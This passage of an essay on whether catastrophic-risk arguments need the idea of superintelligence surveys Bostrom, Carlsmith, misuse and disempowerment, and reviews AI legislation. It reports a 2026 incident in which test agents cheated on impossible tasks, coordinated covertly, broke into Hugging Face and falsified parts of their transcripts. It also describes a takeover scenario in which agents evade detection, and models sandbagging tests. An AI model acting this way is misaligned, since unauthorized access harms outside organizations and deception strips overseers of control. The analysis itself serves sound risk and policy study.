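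The repaired argument still requires one system to be far more capable than all its rivals, and the size of that gap depends on how fast AI improves. If the leading developer is six months ahead and the amount of research an AI system can do in a day doubles every year, the leader's system can do about 1.4 times as much as its closest rival. If that amount doubles every month, the leader's system can do 64 times as much. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection that knowledge of AI spreads between countries within months is strong in the first case and weak in the second. This is why Bostrom's argument depends heavily on an intelligence explosion.

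Benthall thinks an intelligence explosion is unlikely. In Bostrom's own model, intelligence grows at a rate equal to "optimization power" (the effort put into improving a system) divided by "recalcitrance" (how hard the system is to improve). If a system puts a fixed share of its growing intelligence into improving itself, and recalcitrance stays the same, its intelligence grows exponentially. But Benthall points out that recalcitrance might rise too, because a system is likely to make the easiest improvements first. If a system that has become twice as intelligent puts in twice the effort but finds each further improvement twice as hard, its intelligence rises by the same amount every year.

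Benthall's argument about the limits of self-modification bears on which case is more likely. If the hardware and data that a system needs for better predictions get harder to obtain as it improves, the system becomes harder to improve further, and the chance of an intelligence explosion may be negligible. Benthall concludes that people worried about AI should pay more attention to who can collect and store data.

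This reasoning depends on as large an assumption as Bostrom's does. A system that earned money could buy hardware, and a popular one would receive new data from its users every day. The acceleration that METR measured at Anthropic in 2026 suggests that improvements weren't getting harder fast enough to cancel out the extra effort, though much of that effort came from human researchers and additional computing power. If Benthall is right, a sudden takeover by one system is much less likely, but slower catastrophes remain possible, including ones that involve many systems.

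### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith's argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) doesn't require an intelligence explosion or a single dominant system. He invites readers who dislike the word "intelligence" to substitute abilities such as planning, learning and communicating. He accepts that intelligence has many dimensions but thinks comparisons are still possible, just as a mansion can be better to live in than a shack.

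His argument is about systems with three properties:

- **Advanced capability.** They outperform the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, military or political strategy, engineering and persuasion.
- **Agentic planning.** They make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, using models of the world.
- **Strategic awareness.** Those models represent, with reasonable accuracy, what gaining and keeping power over people and the environment would lead to.

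Carlsmith then gives six premises about what will happen by 2070, each of which assumes the ones before it:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build such systems.
2. People will have strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. It will be much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy.
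4. Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways and do a great deal of damage, say more than $1 trillion in total.
5. Some of this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
6. This will be an existential catastrophe.

He put the chance that all six premises are true at about 5 per cent in 2021, and raised it to more than 10 per cent the next year. If each premise had a 60 per cent chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all six are true would be just under 5 per cent.

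The capability in the first property is much weaker than superintelligence, because it covers only "some set of tasks", while Bostrom's definition covers virtually all domains. A system could have this capability if it were superhuman at engineering and military strategy but hopeless at jokes and driving. Kelly's argument against a single scale of intelligence, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel's, don't count against such a system. How much room there is to improve on human performance still matters, but only in the tasks that bring power.

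The fifth premise is harder to support without superintelligence. Systems slightly better than the best people at two or three tasks might do $1 trillion of damage, but to disempower humanity permanently they would have to defeat governments, armies and companies that had AI of their own. That is more plausible the further ahead the systems are and the more of the relevant tasks they lead in, so something close to superintelligence is again a reason to believe the premise. A large number of systems could partly make up for a smaller lead, since Carlsmith counts their combined effects.

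The third and fourth premises rely on the idea that power is useful for almost any objective. That idea is plausible, but it doesn't establish how far a system would go to get power. A dentist could do more dentistry with a billion dollars, but very few dentists steal to get more money. Carlsmith is especially concerned about a system that did go that far because it would resist correction, whereas a leak from a nuclear plant is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread.

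80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* gives a more recent version of the argument that also doesn't require superintelligence. It starts from the claim that people will probably build advanced AI with long-term goals. Long-term goals are a useful addition to Carlsmith's list of properties, because a system that only aims to finish today's task has little use for power next year.

### A new superintelligence among 3,000 people

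Sotos argues that building a superintelligence would add little to the total risk. He separates a "central system", which makes decisions, from the "peripheral systems" through which it acts on the world, such as weapons, machinery and words. However intelligent a central system is, it can't harm anyone without peripheral systems. Even an ordinary mind can do terrible harm with the right ones. For example, the Soviet security apparatus killed a million people for Stalin in two years, which he could not have done in Switzerland.

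At first, a superintelligence would have only the peripheral systems that already existed. People can use those too, with the help of software that is superhuman at one or two things. Sotos estimates what one more dangerous mind would add. Suppose N people are each able to end civilization, and each independently has a probability P of doing so in any year. The median time until one of them does is:

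median years = ln 0.5 ÷ (N × ln(1 − P))

With 3,000 people and a P of one in a million, the median is 231 years. Adding a superintelligence with the same P shortens it by only 28 days. With 30,000 people, the median is 23 years, and adding the superintelligence shortens it by less than seven hours. Even a superintelligence 100 times as dangerous as one of the 3,000 people would add only as much risk as 100 more people, shortening the median by about seven years.

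The result depends almost entirely on the P that Sotos gives the superintelligence. He also considers a P of 5 per cent a year, which he treats as roughly equivalent to adding 50,000 people, and replies that a world with that many dangerous people is closer and more probable than a murderous machine. But in the example with 3,000 people, adding this one machine cuts the median from 231 years to about 13. Sotos considers 5 per cent a year generous, because in 2008 researchers estimated a 5 per cent chance that a superintelligence would kill a billion people at any time before 2100. If their figure is spread evenly over the 92 years and applied to ending civilization, the median falls only to about 195 years. People who fear superintelligence disagree with Sotos mostly about this probability, and the formula can't settle the disagreement because the probability is one of its inputs.

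The formula also assumes that everyone acts independently, but a superintelligence might help human attackers or catch them. Sotos argues more convincingly that limits on peripheral systems help against every kind of central system. For example, good safeguards against unauthorized use of a nuclear arsenal also make the arsenal harder for a machine to misuse, though they may not stop a very capable one.

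### Misuse and gradual loss of influence

Two other arguments don't require AI to have dangerous goals at all. The argument from misuse has three premises:

1. Some people want to cause great harm but lack the skill.
2. AI will supply much of that skill.
3. Defenses won't improve quickly enough to compensate.

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Is Assisting Cyberattacks* makes the second claim about hacking, arguing that AI lowers the skill needed and so lets more people launch attacks. In Sotos's formula, this means a larger N, the number of people able to end civilization. If AI increased N from 3,000 to 30,000, civilization's median survival time would drop from 231 years to 23 without any superintelligence.

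Narayanan and Kapoor take misuse seriously but focus on the third premise. In passages that the AI Futures Project quotes, they compare building a model that nobody can misuse to building a computer that nobody can use for bad things. They would rather strengthen the targets. Against phishing, for example, they recommend email filters, safer browsers and user training. This is good advice where defenders can find and fix weaknesses as fast as attackers can exploit them, but it is less reassuring where a single successful attack could cause a disaster. Most misuse would still be far less severe than extinction, because few attackers want to kill everyone and even fewer could get the means.

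The argument from gradual loss of influence is about dependence:

1. AI will become cheaper or better than people at more and more of the work that keeps companies and governments running.
2. Institutions serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers.
3. As institutions need people less, people will have less influence over them.
4. Competition will make this hard to stop, because a company or country that refuses to hand work over to AI will fall behind.

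No machine has to seek power or outperform the best humans for this to happen. A system as good as an average administrator at a hundredth of the cost would be enough. Nobody has to decide to hand over control either. The AI Futures Project notes that hospitals were slow to adopt AI for predicting sepsis, but that one study found 76 per cent of doctors were using ChatGPT in clinical decisions, mostly without going through their institutions.

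The third premise is the most doubtful. In many democracies, retired people have a lot of political influence because they vote and own property, even though few employers need their labor. But governments funded by oil revenue have often been less answerable to their citizens than those funded by taxes, though scholars disagree about how far oil is the cause. Narayanan and Kapoor would also question what follows from the first premise, since in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay they expect a growing share of human jobs to consist of controlling AI. But they do count concentration of power and mass surveillance among the harms that a normal technology can cause.

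### Whether people can withhold power

In AI Snake Oil, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that arguments in which AI itself takes control conflate capability with power, which people can withhold. They conclude that people can choose to keep AI as a tool "regardless of capability level", and that there is no critical point in its development after which humanity can't stay in control.

This argument works well against anyone who infers power directly from intelligence. Engineers can also act on it, for example by following the security principle of least privilege, which gives each program only the access its job requires.

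However, gaining access can itself be a task that a system is good at. Suppose a company gives a system no access to its payroll database. If the system is good enough at breaking into databases, it has a way to get that access anyway. Similarly, a system that is good enough at persuasion could convince a guard to open a door. Capability and power are different, but a system with the right capabilities can use them to gain power over time. Whether people can withhold power therefore depends partly on how good the system is at taking it and how good they are at guarding it.

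The AI Futures Project thinks control is valuable while AI is close to human level, mainly because it buys time to find something better. To illustrate its limits, the project borrows a joke from the computer scientist James Mickens that a good password will protect you from ordinary criminals, but nothing will protect you from Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service. Intelligence agencies that face such opponents don't rely on computer security alone, but also try to make sure their own staff are loyal.

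The comparison assumes that AI will become as formidable an opponent as Mossad, which is part of what the two sides disagree about. It also leaves out the defender's advantage of designing the environment and moving first. An intelligence service chooses when to attack, whereas an AI system starts on someone else's computers. Its owners can watch it there and turn it off, though they may not do so in practice.

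### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well its models could exploit software flaws by running tens of thousands of agents on a benchmark called ExploitGym. It intended to keep the agents isolated from one another. For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI examining about 1,300 transcripts from the test. Two of them work for METR and one works for Redwood Research.

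Many of the agents had tasks that were unintentionally impossible, and they began looking for ways to cheat. About 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how an automated scorer would judge their work. They thought it would check whether they had solved the tasks in the intended way, but according to MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026), OpenAI never ran such a check.

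Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI did not know its agents were doing this. MINT Research adds that OpenAI had monitors that would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the breach, but they weren't running. According to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*, most of the agents stopped at once early on July 12, and nobody knows why. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. OpenAI found out only after July 19, when other agents gained administrator access to one of its own computing clusters and set off an alarm.

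The direct harm was small. Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure* reports that the agents accessed no customer content except five datasets, and that Hugging Face found no evidence of changes to its public models.

None of these agents came close to Bostrom's definition of superintelligence. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks. The incident shows that AI can take harmful, coordinated action against an outside organization long before it greatly exceeds people in virtually all domains. It also supports part of Carlsmith's argument, since the agents sought access that nobody had given them to help them achieve an ordinary goal, passing a test. The damage was far below his $1 trillion threshold, and the incident provides no direct evidence for his fifth premise.

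The case is also a good test of the distinction between capability and power. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) notes that earlier OpenAI models had encountered the same obstacle in the test environment and given up. The newer ones got past it. In that respect the designers had given both the same power, so the agents' power didn't depend only on the environment. The newer models ended up with more because they were more capable, or at least more persistent. Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI called one of the models involved the "highly-persistent internal model", so skill may not fully explain the difference.

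Another case that the Institute for Security and Technology describes fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account better. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems. Claude had been told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but someone had left a real connection open by mistake. People did give Claude the power here, and they could have withheld it by configuring the environment correctly.

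The attack on Hugging Face doesn't show that people have permanently lost control of any AI system. Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) points out that the models ran on OpenAI's computers throughout, so somebody could have unplugged the machines. The Institute for Security and Technology rates the incident at Level 2 on a scale of lost control that goes up to Level 5. It found that the agents were focused on completing their task, not pursuing a broader goal. However, being able to unplug the machines helps only if somebody knows there is a reason to do it, and more than a week passed between the start of the attack and the alarm at OpenAI.

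### Two readings of the same week

On the calmer reading, this was an accident with ordinary causes. The Institute for Security and Technology lists three conditions shared by this case and the other recent incidents it examined: some safety filters were off, the agents had some route to the internet, and nobody was monitoring them in real time. Companies can change all three. Hugging Face also detected the intruder largely with its own AI-based defenses, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's recommendation to strengthen targets.

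The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) compares the OpenAI incident to the Morris worm of 1988, a graduate student's experiment that got out of control and disabled about a tenth of the machines on the early internet. Within weeks, the United States announced a team to coordinate responses to such emergencies. But the wider network of response teams took until about 2005 to build, and the article warns that there won't be that much time with AI.

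Cotra, one of the investigators, gives the more worried reading in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, which she wrote in a personal capacity. She says that compared with the cheating known from six months before, the incident feels "more than 50% of the way" to a full AI takeover. She describes how a later incident could grow if a group of agents kept running secretly inside an AI company, recruited newer models and weakened the systems meant to detect them. The company would hand over more of its work to AI, until the group controlled how it developed its next models. By then governments and armies might depend on those models too. Cotra thought in August that agents would probably be capable of the first step within six months.

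Cotra's 50 per cent is an impression, since nobody can measure the distance to a takeover. The later steps in her account are also predictions that this incident doesn't test. But her point about detection is strong. The agents were trying to fool an automated scorer and made little effort to hide from people, yet about 7 per cent of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated contained small falsifications. Agents trying to deceive human investigators might have left a much less revealing record.

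The incident also exposes a gap in Narayanan and Kapoor's position. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they say that AI's benefits and risks come mainly from deploying it, not from developing it, and they rely on businesses' reluctance to deploy AI they can't control. But OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the main model responsible was an internal prototype that the company didn't intend to release, so no customer could have rejected it as unsafe. Narayanan and Kapoor could close the gap by extending their proposals for auditing and monitoring to tests inside AI companies. This would fit the rest of their view, but it would make safety depend more on the companies' own diligence, or on regulators who could check it.

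People can withhold power from AI, but they have to keep doing it, and how hard this is depends on how capable the AI is. OpenAI had the expertise to contain its agents and a strong interest in doing so, but it still failed. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that OpenAI failed because it didn't use precautions it already had, and that companies usually take more care after an accident. They would need a further argument to show that such precautions will be enough at every level of capability.

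### Which arguments survive

Nobody has reliable probabilities for any of these outcomes. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, in which AI with harmful goals causes a disaster, a speculative risk. They mean that the true risk might be zero and that further research might show this. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers briefly gave a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032 before better measurements resolved the question. By contrast, they think further observation is unlikely to remove the uncertainty about nuclear war.

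The AI Futures Project replies that the two kinds of risk differ only in degree, and that two groups of skilled forecasters once differed tenfold in their estimates of the yearly risk of dying in a nuclear war. It adds that being unsure whether a danger is real is no reason to ignore it. That is right, but it doesn't establish how large the danger is, so the last column below gives only rough comparisons.

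| Argument | Main premises | Does it survive without superintelligence? | Cost of giving up the concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive advantage (Bostrom) | One system's intelligence grows explosively, it gets far ahead of all rivals, and its goals conflict with ours | Not as stated, but a version based on strategy, hacking and research does | Just as severe, but less probable if improvement gets harder in the way Benthall describes |
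| Power-seeking (Carlsmith) | AI beats the best people at some tasks that bring power, makes plans, understands power, and is hard to align | Yes | Great damage stays plausible, but permanent disempowerment is less probable if AI's lead is small or covers few tasks |
| Existing dangers in human hands (Sotos) | Many people can already cause a catastrophe, and narrow software will increase their number | Yes | None |
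| Misuse | Some people want to do great harm, AI gives them the skill, and defenses lag behind | Yes | None, though most cases would fall far short of extinction |
| Gradual loss of influence | AI replaces people in running institutions, which then have less reason to serve them | Yes | Could last as long as a takeover, but a slower process gives people more chances to reverse it |

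## Whether the word helps law and policy

Most arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe can be made without the word "superintelligence", but campaigners and politicians have already written it into a petition, a presidential order and bills in Congress. Because a vague word can be useful in law and a clear one can do harm, the test for each text is what somebody would have to decide before applying it.

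### A petition for a prohibition

The Future of Life Institute released its Statement on Superintelligence on October 22, 2025. The statement calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that the development will be safe and controllable. The institute soon counted almost 65,000 signatures, including those of the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon, and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice.

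Signatories disagreed about whether the Statement calls for a ban. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, described it as an unequivocal call for a global ban. Both descriptions are fair, because a prohibition that ends when developers meet a condition is a ban until then. But the Statement doesn't specify who would decide that the scientific consensus was broad enough.

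The campaign also used two definitions. The Future of Life Institute's preamble refers to AI that outperforms all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, and its press release to AI that does so on "most" of them. A system that outperformed everyone on 60 per cent of tasks would meet only the second definition. Under either definition, a ban on development has to apply before the system exists. A company starting to train a model doesn't know how many tasks the model will outperform humans on, so inspectors would need a rule about the training itself, such as a limit on computing power.

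The institute's poll found that 64 per cent of Americans wanted developers to wait for scientific agreement that superintelligence was safe and controllable. Only 5 per cent supported unregulated development, and Max Tegmark inferred from this that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That doesn't follow, because a person can want strict regulation and still want their country to develop superintelligence first.

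### A new name for all AI

On September 22, 2026, President Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that the US government would start calling AI "super intelligence". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that he said the word "artificial" made AI sound fake. He also said that whoever wins superintelligence wins. In the same speech he rejected international supervision of AI, according to RTL Today's *'Globalist scheme'* (2026). A week later he signed an order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (The White House, 2026), telling federal agencies to adopt the new name.

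*Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) quotes the order's definition, which covers whatever US law already calls artificial intelligence. The law defines that as a machine-based system that, given objectives set by people, can "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments", which would include spam filters and Deep Blue.

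An official could apply this definition fairly easily, since it requires no comparison with people. The harm is that the word now covers both spam filters and machines that might outthink everyone, so anyone who wants to warn about such machines needs another name for them. The order also hasn't produced consistent usage. California's governor told state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence", and a State Department web page uses both terms. Representative Ted Lieu said Congress would reserve "SI" for a frontier language model that had reached, or was close to, "the high bar of super intelligence".

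The order leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now (Dickey, *AI by any other name?*), but it gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a new one (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*). A definition that still covers spam filters would add nothing to current law, and a much stricter one would exclude most of what agencies now call Super Intelligence.

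After Trump met China's president, Xi Jinping, in Washington that September, Axios reported that the two countries had agreed to a "super intelligence" dialogue, with a channel for AI incidents. Diplomats can start talking under a vague name because nobody has to enforce anything yet, but the incident channel needs a more exact rule for what to report. Under the order's definition, a spam filter that lost an important email would count as a Super Intelligence failure, though neither government would want to hear about something so minor. The two sides could instead agree to report any AI system that breaks into another country's computers, without having to settle how intelligent the system was.

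### Definitions with prison terms attached

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 3, 2026, the day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence, pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules, and commit the United States to seeking international agreements (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). Violators could face up to 20 years in prison. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considers the bill unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress.

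Sanders and Casar's official summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines artificial superintelligence in two ways. A system qualifies if it can "match or exceed" people's thinking in "a broad range" of areas, or if someone could easily modify it to do so. It also qualifies if it could plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity".

The first definition is much weaker than Bostrom's. "Match" and "a broad range" describe something closer to AGI, and Greg Brockman thought OpenAI had reached AGI with the model it released that same day. Cappelletti describes the bill as covering a system that "exceeds" human cognitive ability, so the choice of verb might decide whether the law bans future machines or products already on sale. A court would also have to decide whether the humans are average adults or leading experts, what tools they may use, how many domains make a broad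 range, and how much extra training counts as an easy modification. Signatories of a petition can leave these questions open, but legislators writing a criminal law have to settle at least some of them, because American courts may strike it down if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids.

The second definition avoids most of these problems because it describes a danger directly. But it is hard to get evidence that a system meets it, since no one can safely let a system try to overthrow humanity. The bill therefore also bans what Roll Call calls "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions. Experimenters can test for these, but some are very broad as Roll Call reports them, and the one on deception would cover a poker program that bluffs.

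An earlier bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, handles the problem differently. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced it in September 2025. MeriTalk describes its targets as advanced systems, such as those that may attain superintelligence, whose developers would have to give the Department of Energy information before deploying them. But Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* explains that the duty falls on any developer whose system crosses a set threshold of computing power. Superintelligence is therefore part of the reason for the bill, but not the test for who must comply. An inspector can check computing power without a theory of intelligence, though a developer who found a way to train a dangerous system with much less computing power could stay below the threshold.

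### Limits on how far ahead AI may get

On November 30, 2026, The Next Web reported a proposal from Sam Altman and Greg Brockman that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one.

A task-by-task definition gives only a ranking, which isn't enough to establish "how far". The companies would also need a unit and a measure of where people stand on the same scale. Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, warned of superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field", a figure nobody could check for similar reasons.

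The suggested yardstick, log-perplexity, would give the companies a unit but not a human baseline. They could agree not to train any model below 0.70, for instance, without knowing how far above people a model at 0.70 would be. The agreement would limit one stage of training, and only indirectly limit superiority over people. It might still be a good agreement, just as speed limits are useful even though their purpose is to prevent crashes. But the relationship between speed and crashes is well studied, whereas log-perplexity is so far a poor guide to which abilities will appear, and it leaves out reinforcement learning.

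### Who gains from the word

In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think* (2024), Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, objects to the related word "superhuman". She recounts asking Yoshua Bengio how a machine without self-reflection, empathy or moral intelligence could become superhuman just by solving problems faster. She thinks the label leads people to undervalue their own agency. Defenders of the word "superintelligence" can reply that Bostrom's definition compares performance, not worth.

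They have more trouble with Vallor's other point, that nobody has to call AI superhuman to argue that it is dangerous and needs control. She agrees with Bengio that putting powerful but unreliable AI into defense systems and critical infrastructure is dangerous, and that governments urgently need to control it. Her point holds for systems that are dangerous because they fail. It holds less clearly for a system that is dangerous because it succeeds at something its owners didn't want, since the argument for controlling that system depends partly on how large its advantage over people is.

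In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, a December 2025 essay for the magazine Noema, James O'Sullivan of University College Cork writes that "the loudest prophets of superintelligence" are the people building it. He argues that by warning of catastrophe, they present themselves as humanity's indispensable guardians, justify enormous valuations, and make ordinary regulation look trivial. Meanwhile, he says, lawmakers neglect people whom AI already harms, such as warehouse workers whose handheld devices time their movements and moderators traumatized by viewing violent material.

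O'Sullivan's best evidence is a 2023 order by President Biden that put its strongest duties on developers of very large models. But he acknowledges that the order also dealt with labor and discrimination, and Trump revoked it in January 2025, long before the essay appeared. The order shows that officials were paying attention to future systems, but not that they would otherwise have protected the warehouse workers. O'Sullivan doesn't identify a labor or privacy law that failed because legislators were preoccupied with superintelligence.

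O'Sullivan's account of who benefits fits Trump's use of the word very well, since Trump adopted it to make the technology sound better, but it fits badly with Sanders, who wants to imprison people who build superintelligence and whose office calls AI executives "oligarchs". O'Sullivan's remedies also overlap with the bill. He suggests requiring developers to show that their systems are safe before deployment and negotiating international limits on the most dangerous research, though he would also give workers and citizens' assemblies a say over the AI systems that affect them.

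Amber Sinha's *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (2026), published in Tech Policy Press between Trump's speech and the order, argues that mythological language about AI misdirects public concern and derails law. It traces the problem to the phrase "artificial intelligence", which John McCarthy chose for a 1955 funding proposal, largely to set his project apart from the rival field of cybernetics. Sinha makes the same complaint about reports of "rogue agency" and "sandbox breakouts" in the attack on Hugging Face. Such phrases could matter in court, because "the agent went rogue" directs attention to the software, while "the company's monitors weren't running" directs it to people a judge can hold responsible. The superintelligence bills at least avoid that mistake by penalizing developers.

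### What a law needs a name for

Supporters of the term reply that a legislature can't forbid or prepare for something it can't refer to. They can add that many good laws depend on vague words. No one can say exactly how many drinks make a person drunk, so most American states treat 0.08 per cent alcohol in the blood as proof. Sinha concedes part of this by comparing AI with privacy. The legal scholar Daniel Solove described privacy as a cluster of related protections with no single definition, and privacy law works without one.

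The drink-driving limit works because researchers have compared blood alcohol with the records of many crashes. There are no such records for superintelligence, so any number chosen now will be partly a guess. Drug regulation may be a better model. American law requires a manufacturer to persuade the regulator, with trial results, that a new drug is safe, but it doesn't reduce safety to one number. A similar law on AI could put the burden of proof on the developer. It would still need a simple rule, such as the Hawley–Blumenthal threshold, to determine which developers it covered.

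The reply is also weaker than it seems, because a law has to describe what it forbids but doesn't have to use the word "superintelligence". The second definition in the Sanders–Casar bill would work just as well with the label "Class X system". The word is useful because it is broad. A machine that outperformed people at nearly everything could be dangerous in ways that nobody had thought to list, and the word would still cover it.

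### Three substitutes

Thresholds for specific dangerous capabilities are the most developed alternative. OpenAI's "critical" level for cybersecurity led it to slow the release of GPT-6 Astra, and the bill's list of precursors follows the same approach. Testers can use such thresholds to decide what to look for, but the thresholds don't cover dangers that aren't on the list. They can also miss combinations of capabilities. A system slightly below the limits for hacking, persuasion and long-term planning might do more damage than one far above the limit for hacking alone. Test results are also misleading if a model detects the test and deliberately performs below its ability.

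Measuring effects after deployment would catch some of what the lists miss. Regulators could require companies to report accidents, frauds, job losses and changes in how institutions make decisions. Narayanan stresses, in slides for the Knight First Amendment Institute paper hosted by the World Bank, that testing a model doesn't reveal whether products built on it are useful. Nor does it reveal whether they are harmful. Measuring after deployment suits O'Sullivan's warehouse workers, whose problems appear in ordinary workplaces, not in a laboratory. It is a poor safeguard against an irreversible disaster, because the first measurement would come too late. It would also have missed the OpenAI prototype that attacked Hugging Face, because OpenAI never meant to deploy it.

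Early-warning signs cover the period before deployment. A government could track how much of an AI company's research its own models do, how quickly those models improve, and how often they evade monitoring. These signs are most informative about recursive self-improvement and least informative about misuse, since a terrorist might get help from a model that was not improving. Most of the evidence belongs to the companies, which can keep it from the public, as Anthropic did with much of METR's evidence. A government that relied on warning signs would need a legal right to see them and a plan for responding to them.

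The three approaches miss different things, so a government could sensibly use all of them without having to decide whether a system is superintelligent.

### The joint statement

The strongest evidence that policy can do without agreement on superintelligence is *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), written by the people who disagree about it most and published in Asterisk in November 2025. Three of them had co-written *AI 2027*. Some of the group had spent two days at a workshop that July looking for near-term predictions on which they strongly disagreed, but found none. Nicholas Carlini, who brought the group together, wrote the first draft.

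They agree that alignment is unsolved, that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, and that current AI should not have autonomous control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons, data centers or government decision-making. They want developers to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors to test systems during and after training, whistleblowers to have stronger protection, and governments to build enough expertise to follow the technology. They also agree that spreading AI through the economy is generally good, partly because defenders can use it too.

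Their last point is the most closely related to superintelligence. Both sides think a secret intelligence explosion, "or anything remotely similar", would be bad, and that governments should watch for one. Narayanan and Kapoor expect obstacles outside the laboratory to prevent such an explosion, but they can still support monitoring because rapid, secret gains in capability would be dangerous even if they didn't lead to superintelligence.

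For the statement, the two sides agreed to define "strong AGI" as AI that can learn, adapt, act autonomously and coordinate at least as well as top humans, and can do virtually everything people do, but faster and more cheaply. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that if developers built and deployed this within a decade, AI would not be a normal technology. They add that whether something is strong AGI would depend on both the system and its environment, so they don't think anyone could build it in a laboratory alone.

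One prediction behind this agreement was that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. The mathematical results of 2026 already make that look wrong, but the group's policies don't depend on it. Audits and whistleblower protection become more useful if AI advances faster than expected.

The agreement does not extend to the most demanding policies. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. Rodriguez and Cox describe the plan as a verified deal between the United States and China to ban runaway intelligence explosions, followed by a decade of cautious work on alignment. Audits are worthwhile on either view of the future, but such a long delay makes sense mainly to someone who expects superintelligence before 2040 without it. Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect that, and they worry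 that restricting powerful AI would concentrate it in fewer hands.
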